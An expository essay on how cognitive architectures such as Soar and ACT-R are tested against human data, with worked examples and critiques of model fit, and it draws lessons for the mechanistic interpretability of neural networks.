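# Testing models of the whole mind: what cognitive architectures teach the mechanistic interpretability of neural networks

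## Cognitive architectures and what it means to validate one

A cognitive architecture is a theory of the fixed mechanisms of the human mind, written as a computer program. It specifies how memory stores facts, how one step of thought leads to the next, and how thought connects to the eyes and hands. Those mechanisms stay the same whether the person is doing arithmetic or driving a car. Psychologists and computer scientists have built such systems since the 1970s. Two of the best known are Soar, which Allen Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, and ACT-R, which John Anderson developed with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers have compared these systems with people's response times, errors, eye movements and brain scans. Critics have replied that a system with so many adjustable parts could match almost any result. Researchers who study artificial neural networks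 now face a similar dispute. They too propose mechanisms for a large and complicated system, and they need a way to tell whether it really works like that.

### Newell's complaint

The argument for cognitive architectures started with Newell's (1973) *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, a commentary on other people's experiments. It listed 59 phenomena that experimental psychologists were exploring, such as the rapid loss of a short-term memory when another task intervenes, and 24 either-or questions that drove the experiments, such as nature or nurture, serial or parallel processing, and one memory store or two. Newell admired the experiments but was troubled that their results did not combine into a fuller understanding of the mind. Psychologists seemed to hope they could learn about the mind by settling one yes-or-no question after another, as in the game of twenty questions,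 but the questions never got settled. In one of his examples, people hear a different series of items in each ear and find it easier to report all the items from one ear and then all those from the other than to report them in pairs. Psychologists had published hundreds of papers on why. A new explanation had just appeared in *Science*, and Newell was confident that it would not settle the matter either.

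Newell thought the problem was that experimenters often did not know what method their subjects were using. The same person can do the same task in very different ways, depending on goals, background knowledge and small details of the payoff. Averaging over several methods may produce a smooth curve that matches no individual subject. For example, if each person learns something in a single jump, but at different moments, the group average rises gradually. Theories of the time did little to limit the possible methods, because they described components such as a short-term store but left out what Newell called the control structure, the part of a system that determines which operation comes next. Without it, a theorist could always propose another way people might have done the task.

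Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build models complete enough to perform the task, study all of one complex task such as chess, or write a single program that performs many different laboratory tasks. The third suggestion became the programme of his 1990 book, *Unified Theories of Cognition*. ICCM's *Unified Theories of Cognition*, a conference page for the book's 25th anniversary, quotes its premise: "A single system (mind) produces all aspects of behavior." Perception, memory, decision and movement all take part in almost anything a person does. A theory of memory alone therefore needs assumptions about the rest, and those assumptions can change from one experiment to the next. Newell (1992), in *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, presented Soar as one example of a unified theory, and he thought the field needed several attempts.

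*Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) objected that Newell's arguments did not overcome the difficulties of the grand psychological theories of the 1930s or the problem of "irrelevant specification". A program will not run until every detail is filled in, including details the psychological theory doesn't cover, so a reader may not be able to tell which lines of code are claims about the mind. According to Lewis (1999), in *Cognitive modeling, symbolic*, modellers usually answer this by declaring a level of description. For example, they may say that a model's if-then rules belong to the theory but the programming language underneath them does not. This helps only if they make the declaration before the data come in.

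### How an architecture adds 8 and 4

Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, define the architecture as "the fixed system of mechanisms that underlies and produces cognitive behavior". They took the idea from computer hardware, where the same processor can run a payroll program or a game. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, divides the mechanisms into a way of encoding information, a set of basic operations on it, and a control structure that schedules the operations. ACT-R encodes factual knowledge in units called chunks. Its basic operations are production rules, which are if-then rules that can fire when their conditions match the current state of the system. Only one rule fires at a time.

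Suppose a person sees 8 + 4 and has to press a key marked 12. A simple ACT-R model of this needs one chunk and two rules. In the format of the *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial*, the chunk is a record of the type "addition-fact" with three slots, which here contain eight, four and the sum, twelve. The model also uses ACT-R's modules, which are specialised processors for things like vision, memory and the hands. Each has a buffer, a small store through which the rules read the module and instruct it. The run goes like this:

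1. The goal buffer contains the current aim: add 8 and 4, answer unknown.
2. The first rule matches. Its condition is a goal to add two numbers with no answer yet, and its action is a request to memory for an addition fact with those two numbers.
3. The memory module retrieves the chunk and places it in its buffer, where the rules can read the sum.
4. The second rule matches. Its condition is an addition goal together with a retrieved sum, and its action is a command to the hands to press the key for that sum.

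Every step takes time, so an experimenter can compare the program's timing with people's. The *ACT-R Tutorial* (2005) records one run of a different model on a sentence-memory task. In that run, a rule takes 50 milliseconds to fire, a retrieval takes 254, and the key goes down 210 milliseconds after the command. With the same figures, the addition would take 50 + 254 + 50 + 210 = 564 milliseconds, not counting the time to read the digits.

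Nothing in the architecture concerns addition. The modeller wrote the chunk and the two rules for this task and chose some of the numbers that govern the timing. Together, the architecture, that knowledge and those numbers form a task model, and only task models make predictions. Newell and colleagues point out that an architecture that perfectly supported a person's knowledge and goals would be invisible, because the person's behaviour would depend only on that knowledge and those goals. A real architecture shows in delays, slips, forgetting and illusions. Correct answers are therefore weak evidence about an architecture, and response times and errors are much better evidence.

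### When a prediction fails

If people take 900 milliseconds on average but the model takes 564, the task model contains an error, which could be in any of three places.

The fault may lie in a parameter value. If retrieval took 590 milliseconds instead of 254, the model would match exactly. Or the modeller may have given the model the wrong knowledge. Perhaps people count up from 8 instead of recalling the sum, in which case the model needs counting rules. Or the architecture itself may be wrong, say because human memory does not deliver a fact in one step as ACT-R's memory module does. A single average time cannot distinguish these possibilities, but more data might. Counting should take longer for 8 + 4 than for 8 + 2, so a steady rise in response time with the second number would favour the counting rules. That result would not count against the architecture, which can run counting rules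 as easily as retrieval rules.

An architecture A, the knowledge K for a task and the parameter values p together yield a prediction. If an experiment contradicts that prediction, it follows only that at least one of them is wrong. One clear failure is enough to refute the task model, which is the particular combination of A, K and p. Refuting A requires a result that A could not have produced with *any* K and *any* p that the theory allows. Modellers also have good reason to change K or p first, since many other task models depend on A. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought such protection of central assumptions was a normal part of science.

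Taatgen and Anderson describe such a case in *The Past, Present, and Future of Cognitive Architectures*. In the Sugar Factory task, people decide each day how many workers to assign to a factory in order to reach a production target. One model had two production rules, one to make an initial guess and one to recall past experiences. A rival model had five competing strategies and learned which of them succeeded more often. Its builders then presented new data that their model fitted and the original two-rule model did not, but a modified version of the two-rule model fitted the new data too. The dispute was about models of the task and did not resolve any question about the architecture.

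How much freedom K gives depends on the kind of data. Lewis points out that general computational frameworks are universal, meaning they can in principle carry out any computation, so an unlimited number of programs can reproduce the same behaviour. If the data consist only of people's answers, some set of rules will nearly always produce them. Times, errors and memory load are harder to reproduce, because each method uses a definite number of steps, and each step takes time, can go wrong and may add to memory load.

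A modeller can also give up some of the freedom in p. Newell praised Donald Dansereau's thesis on mental multiplication, such as 17 × 638. Dansereau's model had half a dozen or more parameters, such as the time to move an item in memory, and he estimated each in separate small studies instead of adjusting them until the model matched the multiplication times. An architecture offers a similar discipline on a larger scale if its users keep the same values from task to task, although the program does not require this.

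### Fit, falsifiability, identifiability and mapping

Four terms come up whenever researchers argue about such models.

*Fit* is how closely a model's output matches the data. Researchers measure it in several ways, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a model gives times of 500, 550 and 600 milliseconds for three problems and people take 700, 750 and 800. The correlation is perfect, but every prediction is 200 milliseconds too short. The value of a good fit also depends on the number of *free parameters*, which are numbers the modeller set using the data being explained. A modeller who sets retrieval time to 590 milliseconds so that the model's total matches the 900 people took will get an exact fit but learn nothing from it. If the model then predicts the right time for a new task with the same 590, that is some evidence for the model. For this reason, Taatgen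 and Anderson rank predicting new experiments above fitting old ones.

A theory is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would contradict it. Whether an architecture is falsifiable depends on the commitments that no task model may override. Varma notes that ACT-R fires one rule at a time, while another architecture, 4CAPS, fires every rule that matches. ACT-R's restriction rules out some patterns of behaviour, whatever knowledge the modeller writes. An architecture that ruled out nothing would fit any data, so a good fit would not be evidence for it.

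A model is *identifiable* if the available data can single it out among models with different mechanisms. *Beyond Single-Level Accounts* (Cooper and Peebles, 2015) describes a study in which the data could not do this. People learned to diagnose virtual patients by asking about symptoms, making a diagnosis and receiving feedback on each trial. Cooper and two other colleagues compared three kinds of model on this task. One updated probabilities by Bayes' rule, another strengthened and weakened associations, and the third formed and tested hypotheses. All three reproduced the main effects once the researchers had added suitable assumptions, such as particular starting probabilities in the first, random noise in the second and decaying memory in the third. The fit of any one model was therefore no reason to favour its mechanism over the others.

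A *mapping* is a stated correspondence between parts of a model and parts of a brain or a network. Adding one lets the model make more predictions. If a modeller assigns the memory module to a brain region, that region should become active when the model retrieves 8 + 4 = 12. But the mapping is also an assumption that can be wrong. As Cooper and Peebles note, several regions may share one function and one region may serve several, so a mismatch in a brain scan may count against the mapping but not the model.

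### The same questions about neural networks

The developers of a neural network, such as a large language model, design its training process but do not write the computations it ends up performing, which training leaves behind in a very large set of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal variables and computations. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count a network's decision-making as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach practical goals such as controlling it. Reverse engineering a network means dividing it into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. Individual neurons are poor parts because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers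 therefore look for *features*, units or directions in the network's internal activity that they take to stand for something, and for *circuits*, sets of connected parts that they take to carry out a computation. They can test a circuit by *intervention*, which means changing an internal state on purpose and observing the effect on behaviour. Researchers need to look inside a network because it may not compute an answer the way a person would. For example, a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, used a Fourier transform, a method built on waves, where a person might simply add and carry.

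Explaining one circuit for one behaviour at a time produces a collection much like Newell's list of 59 phenomena. A whole-system account would instead use one set of parts and one set of rules for their interaction to explain everything the network does. Circuit tracing, which replaces parts of the network with a more readable model, is a step in that direction. Anyone attempting such an account has far better access to the network than a psychologist has to the mind. Newell compared finding the mind's control system to working out a computer's machine language from the outputs of running programs, without ever seeing any code. Interpretability researchers with access to a network can read every number in it, change any internal state and run it again. They still have to decide how to divide the network into parts, what each part stands for and how much error to tolerate. When a prediction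 fails, they must work out which assumptions to give up, as the modeller with the 900-millisecond result had to.

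## Soar: one set of mechanisms for every task

Soar was Newell's example of what a unified theory could look like. It began in the early 1980s with the claims that all long-term knowledge, even facts and memories of past events, takes the form of if-then rules, and that a single mechanism, chunking, creates every new rule. Johnson (1997), in *Control in Act-R and Soar*, lists both claims among Soar's theoretical commitments at the end of 1996. A theory with one memory and one kind of learning leaves its builders less to adjust than a theory with a separate mechanism for each kind of knowledge. It is also easier to prove wrong, and Soar's builders have since given up both claims.

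### Adding 8 and 4 in Soar

Soar treats every task as a search in a *problem space*, which consists of a starting state, one or more goal states and a set of *operators*, the actions that turn one state into another. In chess, the states are positions and the operators are moves. Take again the person who sees 8 + 4 and has to press the key marked 12, and suppose that this person can count but has never learned the sum. With the mechanisms that Lewis, Huffman and colleagues (1990), in *Soar as a Unified Theory of Cognition*, describe, a Soar model of the task could run as follows:

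1. The current state contains 8 + 4 and no answer. Every rule whose conditions match fires, all in parallel, and the results may trigger more rules. Some rules propose operators. Others register preferences, for example that one operator is better than another.
2. When no more rules can fire, a fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects one operator, here "find the sum". Steps 1 and 2 make up one *decision cycle*.
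3. A rule containing the sum would now write 12 into the state. The model has no such rule, so it reaches an *impasse*.
4. Soar creates a subgoal with its own problem space. The operators there count up from 8, one per decision cycle: 9, 10, 11, 12.
5. The result, 12, goes back to the original state. That resolves the impasse, and the subgoal disappears.
6. Chunking traces the result back to the parts of the original state that it depended on, and adds a new rule: if the task is to add 8 and 4, the sum is 12.

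The next time, the new rule fires at step 3 and there is no impasse. The ACT-R model kept the same fact in a separate memory and had to retrieve it, whereas the original Soar stores it only as a rule. Soar's users call a learned rule a chunk, but in ACT-R a chunk is a unit of factual knowledge.

Laird (2021), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, gives three causes of an impasse: no rule proposes an operator, the rules propose several without a way to choose among them, or, as here, no rule can carry out the operator that Soar selected. Soar responds to each by creating a subgoal, and the work inside it can take any form, such as counting, trying each option in turn, or asking someone for help. Soar therefore needs no separate planning module. Chunking only summarises what happened in the subgoal, but *Flexibly Instructable Agents* points out that the steps there can include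 inductive guesses as well as deductions, so one mechanism can produce several kinds of learning. Johnson also cites early work in which many general problem-solving methods emerged from Soar's control scheme once the modellers added a few small pieces of knowledge. For example, a rule that prefers whichever operator brings the state closer to the goal is enough for the model to move towards the goal step by step.

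### Counting operators

To predict a response time, a modeller counts decision cycles, multiplies by a fixed time per cycle, and adds the time for seeing and moving. Lewis and colleagues assumed that one access to the rules takes on the order of 10 milliseconds and that a whole cycle, with several accesses, takes on the order of 100. Johnson puts the cycle at roughly 50 milliseconds, an estimate of the shortest time a person needs for one deliberate mental act. At 100 milliseconds per cycle, the first attempt at 8 + 4 takes half a second because it uses five operators, and the second takes a tenth of a second because it uses only one.

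In his 1990 book, Newell applied Soar to *stimulus-response compatibility*, the finding that some pairings of signals and responses are easier than others. For example, when a row of lights sits above a row of buttons, people are faster to press the button directly under the lit light than the one in the mirror-image position. Fitts and Deininger (1954), in *S-R Compatibility*, attributed such effects to hidden steps of encoding or decoding between the senses and the muscles. Soar represents those steps as operators, which a modeller can count. Suppose the direct pairing needs two operators, one to note the light's position and one to start the press, while the mirrored pairing needs four, because the person must also measure the light's distance from the centre and carry it over to the other side. Seeing and moving take equally long in both conditions, so the predicted difference is the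 time for two operators, which is 200 milliseconds with the larger constant and 100 with the smaller.

A constant that is uncertain by a factor of two predicts the size of a single effect poorly, but the uncertainty matters less across a series of conditions. A third pairing that needs six operators should add the same delay again, whichever constant is right. A modeller can therefore estimate the constant from one pair of conditions, keep it fixed, and test it on the others. This is a quantitative test, provided the modeller also settles the list of operators in advance, because adding an operator after seeing the times can correct almost any wrong prediction.

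But we would learn little about Soar in particular even from a very accurate prediction of this kind, because making it requires only a list of steps and a time for each. The prediction would be the same without impasses, preferences or chunking. Historically, the approach did not depend on Soar either. *A theory of stimulus-response compatibility applied to human-computer interaction* (John, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) had already applied it to people working at computers. The book also covers typing, and *A Quantitative Model of Expert Transcription Typing* (John, 1993) gives numerical predictions for skilled typists using a model based on the Model Human Processor, an older framework by Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Newell.

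As people practise, a rule learned by chunking could replace the extra operators of the mirrored pairing, so the disadvantage should shrink. But the predicted change is too fast. In the addition example, a single success removed the impasse for good, and people usually improve much more slowly than that.

### Chunking and the power law of practice

People get faster at a task with practice, following a regular pattern called the *power law of practice*. If T is the time a task takes on the Nth attempt, then T = B × N^(−a), where B is the time on the first attempt and a measures how quickly practice helps. With B = 1,000 milliseconds and a = 0.5, the fourth attempt takes 500 milliseconds, the sixteenth 250 and the hundredth 100. The gains shrink with practice but never quite stop. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve is a straight line.

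Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, tried to explain the law with an early form of chunking. They used an experiment by Robert Seibel in which people face ten lights, each with its own button, and press the buttons for the lights that are on. There are 1,023 possible combinations, and Seibel's data cover 76,725 trials, enough for 75 rounds of all of them. The model starts by handling each light separately. Whenever it deals with two patterns in succession, it can combine them into a larger one, which it can later handle in a single step.

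Learning slows because larger patterns recur less often. A given light is on in about half of the trials and a given pair of lights in about a quarter, but a given combination of all ten lights turns up only once in 1,023 trials. The model learns small patterns first and can use them almost at once and very often. Larger patterns save more time per use, but the model can seldom use them. Rosenbloom and Newell argued that most task environments have this structure, which would explain why the law holds so widely.

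Their simulated curve was close to a straight line on the logarithmic graph over 72,633 trials. However, the full model had completed only nine trials, with five lights and the left hand, because running it for longer required too much computation. The long curve came from a faster program that worked out which patterns the model would have learned and used them to estimate the time in program cycles. The result shows that the shape of the model's learning curve belongs to the same mathematical family as people's, but not that the model improves by the same amount or takes the same time.

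For the long simulation, Rosenbloom and Newell also had to assume that the model learns a pattern with a probability of only 0.01 at each opportunity, which slows it down about a hundredfold. If it learned at every opportunity, it would master all 1,023 combinations within three to four passes, or about 3,400 trials, while Seibel's subjects were still improving after 70,000. According to their theory, people learn patterns at a constant average rate, but the theory doesn't explain why the rate should be this one.

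The model also ran in an earlier system, Xaps2, where chunking joined patterns that the model handled one after the other. In Soar, chunking summarises the work done in a subgoal. The idea is similar but the mechanism is different, so the 1982 curve is only indirect evidence for Soar.

### The other tests

Besides reaction times and practice, the 1990 book applied Soar to memory for past events, logical syllogisms, following instructions, and how children get better at predicting which side of a loaded balance beam will go down. Newell acknowledged that these treatments "vary in depth and adequacy". The progress report by Lewis and colleagues from the same year describes the tests more exactly.

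The most quantitative of its four examples concerned continuing a series such as A, B, A, C, A, ?. The Soar model solved ten of the fifteen series in a classic set, and the five it failed were among the hardest. For the ten it solved, the number of decision cycles corresponded closely to the relative difficulty of the series for people. The model also learned as it worked, but nobody had yet compared its learning with people's.

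The architecture limited how NL-Soar, a model of language comprehension, could process each word. Someone who reads 200 to 300 words a minute has 200 to 300 milliseconds for each word, which is time for two or three decision cycles. No model can work through grammar and meaning in subgoals that quickly, so learned rules have to do most of the processing. In a preliminary analysis of a very small set of sentences, about half of the learned rules applied only to particular words, and most of the rest were also fairly specific. What the model learned from one sentence therefore carried over to others only to a limited extent. If Soar is right, fluent readers must have a very large number of such specific rules, but the project had not tested this prediction on people.

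The other two examples were qualitative. One model reproduced in detail 67 seconds of a single programmer searching an online help system, including three failed attempts to find the right text and two changes of strategy. The modellers could shape the rules to fit this one episode, so the match mainly shows that Soar can produce this kind of behaviour. The last example was a pair of robots, which Lewis and colleagues did not present as psychological models.

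### Cooper and Shallice's critique

Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice examined this record in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*. Their methodological objection started from the grand theories of the 1930s, such as Clark Hull's attempt to derive behaviour from a small set of laws of learning. They thought unified theories needed rigorous testing and unusual care about method, and that Soar research had not provided enough of either. They did not think the difficulties of the 1930s theories made unified theories impossible.

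Their computational objection was that Soar did not specify clearly enough which computations the theory claims take place in the mind. For example, in the 1990 version the decision cycle selects problem spaces and states as well as operators, while in Laird's account of the current version it selects only operators. Johnson warns that his comparison of Soar with ACT-R holds for the programs available at the end of 1996. A critic who finds a problem in one version may learn that the next one works differently.

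Cooper and Shallice also objected on empirical grounds, because Soar did not fit the data well when they compared the two closely. Johnson agreed that Soar had been tested less than ACT-R, and identified some results it handled badly. People choosing between two moves usually pick the better one, but sometimes pick the other. The odds depend separately on how well a move has worked before and how close it brings them to the goal. Soar's preferences instead made it always select the best operator, or pick one at random if several were equally good. But Johnson found that Soar was better than ACT-R at switching between tasks and abandoning a goal when circumstances changed.

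The problem of irrelevant specification underlies the computational objection. The 1982 practice model shows how details outside the theory can affect a program's results. The theory assumes that people store patterns, that one large pattern takes less time than its parts, that people learn at a constant average rate, and that larger patterns recur less often. To get a running program, Rosenbloom and Newell also had to write particular rules and goals. These took 13 cycles per trial plus 31 cycles for each pattern, and the four assumptions imply neither number.

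Yet the numbers affect the learning curve. A trial with five separate patterns takes 13 cycles of overhead plus 31 for each pattern, or 168 in total. Once the model has learned the whole combination as one pattern, the trial takes 13 + 31 = 44 cycles, so practice makes it almost four times as fast. If another programmer had written the same theory with an overhead of 100 cycles per trial, the times would be 255 and 131 cycles, and practice would slightly less than double the speed. If people's improvement happened to match the first program, the match would be partly due to the overhead of 13 cycles, which nobody proposed as a fact about the mind. A modeller can find out how much such details matter by changing them and checking whether the match survives, but that takes extra work, and a single good fit doesn't show that the check is needed.

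### What Soar's defenders answered

Some of these worries had come up earlier, in commentaries on Newell's book in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. In *Problem spaces, language and connectionism*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes wrote that he enjoyed the book but doubted that describing every task as a problem space meant much. He compared this to a "particle-space hypothesis" in physics, which would formulate every problem in terms of particles. The formulation might always be possible, but physics would advance only when someone added specific assumptions about how particles behave. Suppes also complained that the book contained very little about language. Earl Hunt and Duncan Luce titled their commentary "SOAR as a world view, not a theory".

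Newell replied to the commentators in *SOAR as a unified theory of cognition* (1992) and died the same year. He therefore never answered Cooper and Shallice, but two arguments from this period are relevant to their critique.

Lewis and colleagues argued that integration reduces a modeller's freedom. The series-completion model borrowed its structure from Soar's model of language and its way of directing attention from work on reasoning. A change that improved the fit to the puzzles might have made one of the other models worse. This is a good answer to the charge that a modeller can adjust anything, as long as the models share their parts. Lewis and colleagues also expected a project with many independent researchers to cover a wide range of tasks before it covered any in depth. That reasonably explains why the evidence is thin, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

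Newell's other argument, about function, was that theorists of short-term memory never had to show that a person with the memory limits they described could still behave intelligently. A complete architecture must pass that test, and Soar has done well on it. Taatgen and Anderson discuss TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot that followed briefings, flew many kinds of mission and talked with controllers in restricted English. About 100 of these pilots took part in a military exercise with 3,700 computer-controlled vehicles, and their behaviour seemed human enough for the purpose. But the builders took the model's more than 8,000 rules from experts and from standard doctrine and tactics, and did not use Soar's learning mechanism. Taatgen and Anderson ask how much of the success was due to the architecture and whether a completely different model might have done as well, neither of which can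 be determined from the exercise.

### The end of the single mechanism

Soar now has three long-term memories. Besides the rules, Laird describes a *semantic memory* for facts and an *episodic memory*, which automatically records the contents of working memory as events unfold. Taatgen and Anderson trace semantic memory to ACT-R. Soar also learns in more than one way. Chunking still creates rules, reinforcement learning adjusts how strongly Soar favours an operator based on the rewards that followed it, and the two newer memories each have their own way of storing new contents.

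The addition example shows why a separate memory for facts was useful. The rule "if the task is to add 8 and 4, the sum is 12" applies only when the task is to add 8 and 4. It can't be used to find what to add to 8 to get 12, although a person who knows the fact can use it both ways. Johnson explained that the original Soar could learn a fact only by learning a rule that specified when the fact would be needed. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) points out that in semantic memory, any part of a fact can serve as the cue for retrieving it. Reinforcement learning also gives Soar a graded preference for what has worked before, which the version Johnson examined lacked.

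These changes make Soar more capable, and some of them make it more like a person. They also let Soar produce results that would once have counted against it. Laird notes that Soar doesn't limit the size of working memory, which makes complex programs easier to write but makes Soar less likely to reproduce how people manage a limited short-term memory. That choice fits Soar's main goal today, which Laird describes as building general AI agents, while he describes ACT-R's as modelling human behaviour. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) still presents Soar as an attempt at a unified theory of cognition.

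Soar still uses chunking, and chunking still learns too quickly to match people. In standard Soar, a model can use a rule after learning it once. To model closely how people learn procedures, Laird's group had to change the architecture so that the model must learn the same rule several times before using it. Rosenbloom and Newell had dealt with a similar problem almost forty years earlier by setting the probability of learning to 0.01.

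## ACT-R and the fan effect: what a close fit shows

Unlike the original Soar, ACT-R stores facts in a separate memory, and a few equations determine how long each fact takes to retrieve. The *fan effect*, which Anderson reported in 1974, is a good test of these equations. The more facts people have learned about something, the longer they take to recognise any one of them. ACT-R fits this effect very closely. Psychologists disagree about how strongly such a fit supports a model, and the fan effect is simple enough to examine their disagreement with a numerical example.

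### Ten days of practice

*An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) models an experiment that Peter Pirolli and Anderson published in 1985. Participants learned sentences that each put a person in a place, such as "A hippie was in the park", and practised recognising them for ten days. Each person and each place occurred in either one or three of the sentences. The number of facts attached to a person or place is its *fan*. The person and the place each have a fan of one in a 1–1 sentence and a fan of three in a 3–3 sentence.

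People took longer to recognise high-fan sentences than low-fan ones. They got faster at all the sentences with practice, and eventually recognised high-fan sentences faster than they had recognised low-fan ones at the start. The fan effect, measured in milliseconds, also shrank but was still substantial after ten days.

### The equations

In ACT-R each sentence is a chunk, and each chunk has an *activation* A, which determines how quickly memory can retrieve it. For a sentence with the terms "hippie", "in" and "park", the equation is:

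A = B + W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + W₃S₃

B is the *base-level activation*, which reflects how often and how recently the person has used the fact. Each W is the share of attention that goes to one of the three terms, and the S beside it is the strength of the association between that term and the fact. Anderson and colleagues divided attention equally, so every W is 1/3. An association gets weaker as the fan of its term increases:

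S₁ = S − ln(fan₁)

S is a constant, here 1.5, and ln is the natural logarithm. S₁ is 1.5 if the hippie occurs in one sentence and 1.5 − 1.10 = 0.40 if the hippie occurs in three.

Practice and forgetting both act through the base level:

B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

Here n is the number of times the person has practised the fact, each t is the time since one of those practices, and d is the rate at which the effect of a practice decays, usually 0.5. If someone practised a fact 100 seconds ago and 400 seconds ago, its base level is ln(0.10 + 0.05) = −1.90. With only the older practice, it would be −3.00. The equation comes from a study by Anderson and Lael Schooler of how well an item's past occurrences predict whether people will need it again, so it has some support from outside the fan data.

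When practices come at regular intervals, the equation simplifies to roughly B = C + 0.5 × ln(n), where C depends on the interval. The 0.5 in this formula is 1 − d. The last equation turns activation into time:

response time = I + F × e^(−A)

I is the time needed to read the sentence and press a key, F is a scale factor, and F × e^(−A) is the retrieval time. ACT-R has one more memory equation, which accounts for retrieval failures by giving the probability of success as 1/(1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s)), where τ is a threshold and s is the amount of random noise in activation. A chunk with activation at the threshold has an even chance of being retrieved. The fan model deals only with response times and doesn't use this equation.

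### A worked example

Suppose both fans increase from 1 to 3. Each of the two associations weakens by ln(3) = 1.10 and has a weight of 1/3, so activation falls by 0.73. Retrieval then takes about e^0.73 = 2.1 times as long, regardless of how much practice the person has had. Quadrupling the practice raises activation by 0.5 × ln(4) = 0.69, which halves the retrieval time at any fan.

Anderson and colleagues set C to 0 and estimated two values from the data, I = 597 milliseconds and F = 890 milliseconds. The table shows the resulting retrieval times, and adding 597 milliseconds to each gives the full response time. The calculation leaves out the word "in", which adds the same activation to every sentence, so the ratios between the entries are exact but the milliseconds are only illustrative.

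| Practices | 1–1 | 1–3 or 3–1 | 3–3 | Fan effect (3–3 minus 1–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 327 | 472 | 681 | 354 |
| 4 | 164 | 236 | 341 | 177 |
| 16 | 82 | 118 | 170 | 88 |

The correlation between the model's predictions and people's actual times was .986. It doesn't depend on the two fitted values, I and F, because I adds the same time to every prediction and F multiplies every retrieval time by the same positive number. Anderson and colleagues therefore regard the correlation as a test of e^(−A) alone.

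S turns out not to matter either. It adds the same amount to every activation, which multiplies every retrieval time by the same factor, and a different F would cancel that out. The whole model reduces to one line:

response time = I + F′ × (person fan × place fan)^(1/3) ÷ √n

F′ combines F, S, C and the contribution of "in", and this experiment can't separate them. The correlation tests only the form of the equation, including the exponent of 1/3, which comes from the equal weights, and the square root, which comes from the decay rate.

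### What the equations rule out

With the weights at 1/3 and the decay rate at 0.5, no choice of S, I or F would let the model produce any of these results:

- A fan effect that stays the same size in milliseconds as people practise. It has to halve whenever practice quadruples.
- A larger effect for the person's fan than for the place's, or the reverse.
- Two separate delays that simply add up. Raising both fans has to cost about 2.4 times as much as raising one.
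- A 3–3 sentence that never reaches the speed at which people first recognised 1–1 sentences, or reaches it after only twice the practice. It should take about 4.3 times as much.
- Equal gains from going from 1 practice to 4 and from 4 to 16. The first gain has to be twice the second.

Some of these results do occur. In some experiments the fans of the two terms have unequal effects, which Anderson and Lynne Reder explained in 1999 by giving the terms unequal weights. With a weight of 1/2 on the place and 1/6 on the person, raising the fan from 1 to 3 multiplies retrieval time by 1.73 for the place but only 1.20 for the person. In *The Fan Effect*, Radvansky (1999) objected that the difference came from how people organise the facts, for example into one mental picture of a place with several people in it. If the modeller can choose the weights after seeing the response times, the second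 result in the list no longer counts against ACT-R. A modeller could avoid this by basing the weights on something else, such as whether participants were told to concentrate on the person or the place.

### Roberts and Pashler's argument

Roberts and Pashler (2000) argued in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that psychologists were wrong to believe a theory with free parameters because it fitted data closely. They said a reader also needs to know how flexible the theory is, how variable the data are, and how likely other outcomes were, none of which a good fit shows.

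They used "flexibility" to mean how much the theory could not have fitted. The fan model does fairly well by this measure, because its two fitted values cannot produce anything listed above. But a reader can see this only by working through the equations. The .986 alone doesn't show it, because a model with free weights and a free decay rate could have achieved the same number.

The noisier the data, the less firmly they rule out results that the theory could not fit. Suppose the delays from the two fans added up, contrary to ACT-R. A 3–3 sentence would then take 617 milliseconds to retrieve after one practice instead of 681, and 154 after 16 practices instead of 170. To tell the two rules apart, an experiment would need averages accurate to well within 64 milliseconds early on and well within 16 later. A correlation between averages does not show how accurate they are.

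Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Zooming in on what counts as core and auxiliary*, found a case where weak data had misled a field. People looked at several coloured squares and, after a short delay, judged whether one had changed. One theory holds that a person remembers each square perfectly or not at all, the other that memories vary continuously in strength. As people become more willing to answer "changed", their correct detections and false alarms both increase. The first theory predicts that plotting one rate against the other gives a straight line, and the second predicts a curve. An influential 2008 study had favoured the straight line, but the line and the curve nearly coincide over part of the graph, and the data from several of the experiments fell there. When Robinson and colleagues checked the assumptions and chose conditions where the predictions differed clearly,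 the continuous theory did better.

Roberts and Pashler's remaining point is that fitting the actual result is no achievement if the theory could have fitted every plausible one. By 1985 psychologists already knew that higher fans slow people down and that practice speeds them up by less and less, so almost any plausible result would have had that general shape.

A high correlation adds little to this. Suppose that, across the four kinds of sentence and three levels of practice in the table, people's fan effect had stayed at 206 milliseconds instead of shrinking with practice, which would contradict the first prediction on the list. With suitable average times for each level of practice, the correlation between ACT-R's predictions and these imaginary data would still be about .97. Most of the variation comes from the general speed-up with practice and the general slowing with fan, which the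 model gets right in either case. The size of the fan effect at each level of practice would be much better evidence than the overall correlation.

Roberts and Pashler recommended that researchers work out how a theory limits the possible outcomes, check how firmly the data agree with those limits, and ask whether other plausible outcomes would have contradicted the theory. They also claimed that no theory supported mainly by good fits seemed to have led to demonstrable progress.

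### Kepler, and a proposal to stop fitting

Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe answered the historical claim in 2002 with six theories that had first gained support from good fits, three from psychology and three from other sciences, including Kepler's work on the planets. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler considered all three psychological examples flawed. They accepted that the other three were good science, but argued that these supported the original point. It was clear what Kepler's theory ruled out, so anyone could see that the observations might have contradicted it.

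This reply makes the historical claim harder to refute, because a successful fit with clear constraints no longer counts as a counterexample. It also makes their position more moderate than it first appears, since a good fit can support a theory, provided the theory could plausibly have failed to fit. The fan model partly meets this condition. Its equations have definite consequences, but the .986 fit is not a strong test of most of them.

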